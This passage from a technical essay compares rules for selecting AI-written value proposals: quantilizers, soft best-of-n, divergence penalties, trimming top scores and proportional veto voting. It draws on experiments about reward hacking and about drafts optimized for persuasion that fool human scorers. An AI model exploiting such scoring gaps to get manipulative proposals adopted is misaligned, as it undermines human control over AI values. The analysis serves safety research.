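An AI can write drafts quickly, but people need much longer to score them. If 20 people spend ten minutes on each draft, ten drafts take 33 hours of reading and 100 take 333. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth requires this tenfold increase in reading and adds 0.55 standard deviations of quality when there are no outliers. Going on to the top thousandth requires another tenfold increase and adds another 0.42. A reward model would make scoring fast, but its errors would add to the harm that the scores miss.

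The formula for q can also account for the work of producing and scoring drafts. Suppose the developer already knows the cut-off and draws drafts until one clears it, which takes 1/q draws on average. If each draft counts as a loss of g points of quality, the expected total loss is g/q. This has the same form as the penalty for hidden cost, so with evenly spread scores the best fraction becomes √(2(k + g)). With k at 0.005 and g at 0.015, the best q is 20% instead of 10%.

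### When is a quantilizer the best rule?

So far, k has covered only drafts that are worse than they look. Carey asked which rule has the best guarantee when drafts can also be better than they look. In his theorems, k is a net average, so an underrated draft offsets an overrated one. His results fall into three cases.

| How far scores can mislead | Rule with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
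|---|---|---|
| Drafts can be far worse than they look, but not better | A quantilizer | Average score in the top fraction, minus k/q |
| Drafts can be at most c worse than they look, but far better | The top draft or a random draft | Highest score minus c, or average score minus k, whichever is larger |
| Drafts can be far worse or far better than they look | A random draft | Average score minus k |

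In the middle case, selecting from the top tenth can guarantee less than either taking the top draft or picking one at random. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with k at 0.05 and c at 0.6, the top draft guarantees 0.40, a random draft 0.45, and a 0.1-quantilizer only 0.35. The quantilizer does worst because every draft in the top tenth could be overrated by the full 0.6, while underrated drafts elsewhere keep the average overrating at 0.05. If c is only 0.3, the top draft guarantees 0.70 and the quantilizer 0.65.

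Limiting how much any draft can be overrated can favor the top draft, even if people never underrate anything. In that case, if scores are evenly spread and the limit is c, the top draft guarantees 1 − c and the quantilizer guarantees 1 − √(2k), so the top draft is better whenever c is below √(2k). With k at 0.005, the developer should take the top draft if the limit is below 0.1.

The last row of the table holds because any rule other than adopting a random draft must make some draft more likely than the drafter does and another less likely. If the first draft is far worse than it looks and the second far better, so that the errors cancel out in the average over random drafts, the rule adopts the harmful draft too often and the good one too seldom. Making both errors larger can lower the rule's expected quality without limit.

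Value proposals don't clearly belong in any one row. A document that governs a widely used AI could do far more good or harm than its readers expect, which points to the last row. But the harm from a bad proposal may last longer than the loss from missing a good one. If people overlook an excellent proposal, they can adopt it later, whereas a proposal that weakens human control may keep people from correcting it. To the extent that this is true, the worst losses are larger than the largest missed gains, and the quantilizer's case is a reasonable approximation.

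### Proposals that people underrate

People may give a good moral proposal a low score because it is unfamiliar. For example, a draft might tell an AI to give weight to the suffering of insects or the interests of people born centuries from now. Readers might reject it at first but endorse it after years of thought.

Carey's extended bound gives a weaker guarantee when drafts can be underrated by up to u points, even if the quantilizer never adopts an underrated draft. If scores are evenly spread, the best fraction becomes √(2(k + u)) and the guarantee becomes 1 + u − √(2(k + u)).

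| Largest underrating u | Best q when k is 0.005 | Guaranteed quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.64 |
| 0.495 | 100% | 0.495 |

If readers might underrate a draft by half the scale, selection no longer improves the guarantee at all.

This result depends on knowing only the net average, in which underrated drafts can offset overrated ones. A developer who examines a sample of drafts can avoid this by counting each underrated draft as zero and averaging the overrating alone. Dividing that average by q gives a valid upper limit on the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, however much people underrate other drafts, so the original formula for q applies again. Recognizing overrated drafts is still hard, especially if the experts share the public's blind spots.

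Selection discards some good proposals even when the guarantee is sound. Adopting a random draft would give them a chance, but that is a poor reason to give up selection. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is excellent but has a low score. In the model with a correlation of 0.6, these drafts would have to be more than about 1,000 standard deviations better than average for a random draft to have a higher expected value than one from the top tenth. People would also have to ratify the draft, and they would probably reject one they had scored so low.

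Changing how people score the drafts seems more promising than changing q. Readers could have more time with unfamiliar proposals, or hear the arguments for them before scoring. But this would also help drafts optimized for persuasion, since readers who are more open to surprising arguments are also more open to misleading ones. A developer could instead set aside unusual drafts with low scores and ask people about them again in a later round. That would give a good proposal another chance without making any draft more likely to be chosen now.

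## Has softer selection worked where it has been tried, and what are the alternatives?

Researchers have tried softer selection on video games, simulated robots, mathematics problems and chatbot answers, but not on value proposals. The ceilings on probability still apply to value proposals, but the measured gains may not carry over. Some of the tested rules also have no useful ceiling.

### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

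In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the score given to the AI differed from the designer's real aim. In each task, the base distribution was a collection of attempts by human players.

| Task | Score given to the AI | Real aim | What full optimization produced | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | The car stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
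| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | The robot leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | The ball bounced between two bumpers indefinitely | 380 |

An imitator learned from all the human attempts, quantilizers learned from only the highest-scoring half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of them, and an optimizer used reinforcement learning to maximize the score. The quantilizers came closer to the real aim than the optimizer in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer, which learned from the top hundredth, clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, but quantilizers using larger fractions improved little on the imitator there. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

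Carey's theorems gave the quantilizers a guarantee only in Video Pinball, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper. One reason is that each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy the selected attempts, and it could copy them badly. In Video Pinball, narrowing the selected fraction did not clearly raise even the game score. The top hundredth of 380 games is only about four, which is very little to learn from. In Hopper, human players who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting by lean picked out good attempts.

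A developer choosing among value proposals adopts the selected text itself, so copying errors don't arise. The imitator corresponds to adopting a random draft. Selection improves on that only if the score is informative about ordinary drafts, as the quantilizer's mixed results against the imitator illustrate. The quantilizer's advantage over the optimizer carries over less well, because reinforcement learning could find behavior that no human player had shown, whereas best-of-n can only pick a text that the drafter has written. The gap between a quantilizer and best-of-n with a small pool should therefore be narrower than the gap Carey found.

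### Favoring high scores without always taking the highest

Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to win. If draft i has score s_i, its chance of adoption is

e^(λs_i) / Σ e^(λs_j),

where the sum runs over all n drafts. At λ = 0 every draft in the pool has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule turns into ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested this rule on 60,000 answers that a small language model had written to one prompt. They made the score match true quality for most answers, but made a higher score mean lower quality among the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 answers.

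Choosing λ well required knowing the true quality of a sample of answers. At the best λ, score and quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule is likely to pick. At a lower λ, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so raising λ would improve the choice. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining the true scores once, from a stronger but more expensive judge. For value proposals, that judge might be a panel of experts with plenty of time, but experts who miss the same manipulation as ordinary readers would set λ too high.

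In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained small ones to reproduce its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Soft selection with a tuned λ held quality at its peak in cases where best-of-n eventually made answers worse. When higher scores from the small model meant lower quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks an answer at random.

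Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as selection gets stricter, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, at a peak or a dip. If this were always true, a developer who had found a peak could stop tuning. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose drafts are good only if their scores fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.001%. The chance that best-of-n picks a good draft then rises from 9% with one draft to 70% with 20, falls to 1% with 1,000, and rises to over 99% with a million. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises.

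The five-draft example shows how soft selection differs from a quantilizer. The figures for soft selection assume a very large pool.

| Rule | Chance of adopting E | Average true quality | Chance of adopting E if it scored 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 1% | 4.95 | 1% |
| Soft selection, λ = 0.6 | 9% | 5.4 | 98% |
| Soft selection, λ = 1 | 26% | 5.1 | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 6.1 | 10% |
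| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 6.5 | 10% |

No value of λ gives an average quality above 5.4. λ has to be fairly large to separate D from the mediocre drafts below it, but a large λ favors E over D even more strongly. The quantilizer separates D from those drafts without giving E any further advantage.

Soft selection is also sensitive to the size of an outlier's score, as the last column shows. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by replacing scores with percentiles. With percentiles between 0 and 1 and a large pool, λ = 10 makes no draft more than about 10 times as likely to be selected as it would be in a random draw from the pool, the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer. The selected draft's average percentile is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

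*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in robot control, where a bad choice has visible consequences. A model turned camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulation, into which the researchers had built errors, scored them for safety and progress. Without selection, the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule 43.8% of the time and broke a rule 10.3% of the time.

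| Error in the scoring simulation | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The three rows use different degrees of softness because no single setting was best on both measures under every error. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, so some of the improvement may be luck. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, and if those attempts are independent, a four-point gap in safe completion is only about one and a half standard errors. Softening may also have compensated for scores based on only the next five steps, because best-of-75 with an error-free simulation achieved 49.8% safe completion, lower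 than two of the soft results.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that first discards every movement with a predicted safety violation and then takes the remaining one with the most progress. This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. More candidates gave it more chances to find a movement that looked safe and scored well but was unsafe. The same problem would affect a developer who required a minimum approval score and then maximized something else. Choosing at random among the passing candidates should avoid the increase, because drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of passing candidates that are unsafe. The researchers did not test this.

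In all these experiments, soft selection helped when someone could measure results and tune the rule. A community adopting values can't try 600 adoptions and compare them. Someone also has to choose a quantilizer's q, but the ceiling for each q is known in advance.

### Lowering the scores of unusual drafts

Another approach still chooses the highest-scoring draft, but first lowers the scores that are likely to be wrong. Reward models are least reliable on texts unlike those they were trained on, so Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network reproduces that activity badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, and the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the network's error. Training the network requires sample answers but no human ratings.

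The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 answers. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped in every test. On the two harder tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer, so using the model's scores made the results worse.

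Part of the gain came from the questions requiring a set format, which typical answers followed. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the format fell from first place out of 1,000 to 996th, while a short, correct one rose from 976th to first. Value proposals lack this feature, and unusual ones are not so clearly worse. A penalty for being unusual would count against a draft that gave weight to an unfamiliar moral concern, and it would barely affect a draft that was typical except for one harmful clause.

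The method also always takes the top draft after the penalty, so its ceiling is the number of drafts in the pool. A developer could combine it with a quantilizer by picking at random from the top tenth of penalized scores. The ceiling would then be 10, however the drafts are ranked, and the penalty might remove some outliers from the pool.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, vary the degree of caution from one question to the next. Their method looks at how the highest scores in the pool are spaced. If very high scores are rare, it weights answers by an exponential function of their scores, as soft best-of-n does. If many scores crowd together near the maximum, which is what they mean by a heavy tail, it weights answers almost in proportion to their scores. (This is a different sense of the term from heavy-tailed error, which concerns the gap between score and quality.)

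Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. With best-of-n and soft best-of-n, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as the number of answers grew. A rule that always used proportional weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the decline, and it reached higher accuracy than the proportional rule. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers. A human panel may not want to read that many drafts.

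The five-draft example shows why proportional weights achieve so little. They raise the chance of adopting E only from 1% to 1.8%, but they also raise average quality only from 4.95 to 5.2. The adaptive method has a more basic limitation for value proposals. It would treat two drafters identically if their scores followed the same pattern, even if one drafter's highest-scoring drafts were excellent and the other's were manipulative.

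### What a limit on divergence allows

Many of these rules maximize the score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution, but they measure the departure differently. The measures use the ratio of a draft's probability under the rule to its probability under the base distribution. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the drafts the rule adopts, and penalizing it leads to exponential weights. Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio over those drafts minus one, and penalizing it leads to weights that rise linearly with the score. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

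A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a largest ratio of 10. If a developer imposes only one of these numbers as a limit, the table gives the highest probability with which any rule that complies could adopt a kind of draft that the drafter seldom writes.

| Limit imposed | Drafts that make up 1 in 1,000 | Drafts that make up 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
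| KL divergence of 2.3 | 43% | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Probability ratio of 10 | 1% | 0.001% |

Under the KL limit, a one-in-a-million draft can become 200,000 times likelier, because the logarithm shrinks even an enormous ratio to a modest number.

The three limits also require different assumptions about harm. A limit on the ratio keeps expected harm finite whenever the average harm of a random draft is finite. A chi-squared limit also requires finite variance in harm. A KL limit requires harm's tail to be at least as thin as some exponential, so it does not bound expected harm when harm is heavy-tailed. That is why Kwa and colleagues found that a model could reach any average score with almost no KL divergence.

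Best-of-n and its soft version can make a draft at most n times as likely as it was under the drafter, because a draft has to appear in the pool before the rule can choose it. This ceiling applies in addition to any limit on divergence. The weakness of KL penalties therefore matters most when a developer trains the drafter, since training has no pool to limit the ratio.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that when a score has a small mean squared error on typical drafts, the loss from best-of-n can still grow with the square root of the number of drafts, n. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the root mean squared error is 0.05. If the entire error lies in a fraction 3/n of the drafts, each of those drafts can be misrated by 0.05 · √(n/3), which is 0.29 for 100 drafts and 0.91 for 1,000. A pool of n drafts contains at least one of these misrated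 drafts more than 95% of the time, and best-of-n will adopt it if it scores highest. Under the same assumption, a quantilizer's expected error is at most 0.05/√q, which is 0.16 at q = 0.1, however large the pool.

Their analysis also depends on coverage, meaning how likely the drafter is to write good drafts. No selection rule can make up for poor coverage without a large pool of drafts. Sriraman and Block prove that matching an ideal source that writes good drafts up to M times as often as the drafter takes roughly M drafts, even when the scores are perfectly accurate.

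Huang and colleagues proposed a rule, based on the chi-squared penalty, whose results do not get worse as the pool grows. But Sriraman and Block report that, in practice, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly gave better results than this rule or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues call the rule overly conservative because it guards equally against all departures from typical answers, including harmless ones.

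Sriraman and Block's March 2026 paper is a reply to Huang and colleagues. Its more favorable result for best-of-n, mentioned earlier, is about how often the chosen answer beats a random one. The two papers' results are compatible because the cases where best-of-n does badly involve a few answers with very large errors, and these hardly affect how often the chosen answer wins.

The size of a loss matters for value proposals, so the analysis by Huang and colleagues is closer to the concern about outliers optimized for persuasion. But it assumes that true quality is a number and that the score approximates it in the same units. People's rankings of drafts support claims about which of two drafts is better, but they may not support that assumption.

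Sriraman and Block's guarantee also can't establish whether a new draft improves on the values already in force. They extend it to comparisons with sources other than the drafter, but the possible error grows in proportion to how much more likely the other source is than the drafter to produce any given text. The existing values would count as a source that always produces the same document, which the drafter would almost never write word for word, so the possible error is too large for the guarantee to be informative.

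### Discarding the top-scoring drafts

Leaving out the top 1% helps if the worst drafts rank there and does slight harm if they rank a little lower. In a pool of 100 scored drafts, this means removing the highest-scoring one and picking at random from the next nine, instead of from the top ten. This lowers the average percentile of the chosen draft only from 0.946 to 0.941. The table assumes that outliers outscore all other drafts.

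| Share of outliers | Chance of adopting one, top ten | Chance of adopting one, second to tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 44% |

Removing one draft helps a great deal when outliers are rare, because a pool of 100 then seldom contains two, but it helps little when they are common.

The case for removing the top draft also needs some evidence about where the bad drafts rank. A developer could have experts compare a sample from the top 1% with a sample from the rest of the top tenth, without telling them which is which. Removal is justified if the top 1% is worse. This evidence is hard to get when outliers are as rare as one in 1,000, because 90% of the drafts in the top 1% are then good, and the removed draft will usually be good too. But removing one draft loses little, so even a moderate suspicion could justify it.

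Removing the top-ranked drafts would not help if near-identical copies remained, as could happen when a drafter tends to reuse a persuasive argument or a campaign submits the same text several times. The precaution could also stop working over time if the next drafter is trained on adopted drafts, because it would learn from those ranked just below the top, including any that are nearly as manipulative as the ones removed.

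Much heavier trimming would work in the experiment where Khalaf and colleagues reversed the top 5% of scores. A 0.1-quantilizer would have drawn half its picks from that misleading 5%, but a developer who knew where the score reversed could have taken an answer just below that point. Finding that point requires the same true scores as tuning λ.

### Letting voters strike the drafts they like least

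All the rules so far combine people's views into one score and then decide how much to rely on it. Chooi and colleagues instead change how the votes count.

1. Draw a pool of drafts from the base distribution.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining draft they like least.
3. Remove that draft.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one draft is left, and adopt it.

The aim is to give every group blocking power in proportion to its size. Suppose 30% of voters all prefer every draft in a certain set to draft d. They can block d if that set makes up more than 70% of the base distribution. A group of 60% can block d if the set makes up more than 40%. The drafts that no group can block form the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates.

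The proof for a single pool is short. If d survives to the end, each member of the group preferred d to every draft they struck, so none of those drafts can be in the set that the whole group prefers to d. The struck drafts are all different, so a group that made 30% of the strikes removed about 30% of the pool, and the set it prefers to d can't be larger than the remaining 70%.

Chooi and colleagues extend the result from the pool to the whole base distribution by allowing a margin of error. For a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many strikes. They prove that the number of drafts must grow with the inverse square of the margin under any algorithm. The number of drafts does not depend on the number of voters.

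Much smaller pools did well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, and measured the margin by which some group could still block the winner. With a closely related veto rule, that margin averaged at most 0.14 percentage points on any topic. With the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, it averaged 0.3 to 1.1 points. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes did worse than choosing at random on every topic.

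The guarantee carries over to value proposals because it depends only on how people rank the drafts, but the simulated margins may not carry over, since a language model wrote the statements and cast the votes. Real voters would also have a lot to read. Each voter who strikes a draft has to read all the remaining ones, so a pool of 100 would require about 5,050 readings in total, or roughly 840 hours at ten minutes each.

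Like the quantilizer's ceiling, the veto guarantee is relative to the base distribution. A group making up 15% of voters can remove about 15% of the drafts. If 40% of the drafts slight that group, its members can't remove them all. Chooi and colleagues say the base distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without approval training, tuning one to be neutral, or asking a model to write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters.

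Their simulations show that an AI's statement can do worse than a random one when the AI writes for the wrong public. They restricted the electorate to conservative voters and asked a language model, given only the topic, to write a statement of common ground on abortion. Some group could block the model's statement by an average margin of 28 points, compared with 18 for a random statement written from the voters' own perspectives and 0.1 for the veto rule.

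### Does a veto stop a draft that persuades everyone?

A veto works well against a draft that misleads most people but not all. Suppose 95% of voters love a manipulative draft and the other 5% consider it the worst in a pool of 100. The draft survives all 99 strikes only if none of the randomly chosen voters is in the 5%, which happens 0.6% of the time. A rule based on average approval would probably rank the same draft first.

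If a draft persuades everyone, nobody strikes it, so it wins whenever it is in the pool. When the drafter writes such a draft once in 1,000 tries, it wins 9.5% of the time with 100 drafts, the same as under best-of-n, and almost always with the 10,800 drafts in the formal guarantee. A larger pool makes the result fairer to minorities but also more likely to be a draft that persuades everyone.

Random choice can fix this if the voters stop striking drafts before only one is left. Suppose they strike 90 of the 100 drafts and the developer picks one of the remaining ten at random. No draft is then more than ten times likelier to be chosen than if the developer had picked at random from all 100, for the same reason as with a quantilizer, and the chance of adopting the universally persuasive outlier falls from 9.5% to 1%. Minorities lose little of their power to block drafts. A group that makes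 30% of the strikes can still be sure of blocking a draft if it prefers 73% of the pool to that draft, compared with 70% before.

Chooi and colleagues' results support the same combination. They prove that if a group must exceed the usual requirement by a margin ε to block a draft, the unblocked drafts make up at least a fraction ε of the base distribution. Picking at random among them therefore makes no draft more than 1/ε times as likely as it was in the base distribution. They suggest choosing among the unblocked drafts with a points system that favors the most widely liked. That would raise approval, but it would also bring back the advantage of a draft that persuades everyone.

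The veto has a drawback that random choice doesn't remove. The 5% who reject a draft may have noticed a manipulation, or they may dislike a good idea, and the rule treats both cases alike. An excellent proposal that one voter in twenty considers the worst has only a 1% chance of surviving 90 strikes. A developer could allow fewer strikes, say 20, and then pick at random from the ten highest-scoring drafts that remain. The ceiling is still 10. The excellent proposal would then survive the strikes 36% of the time, but so would a manipulative draft if only one voter in twenty noticed the manipulation.
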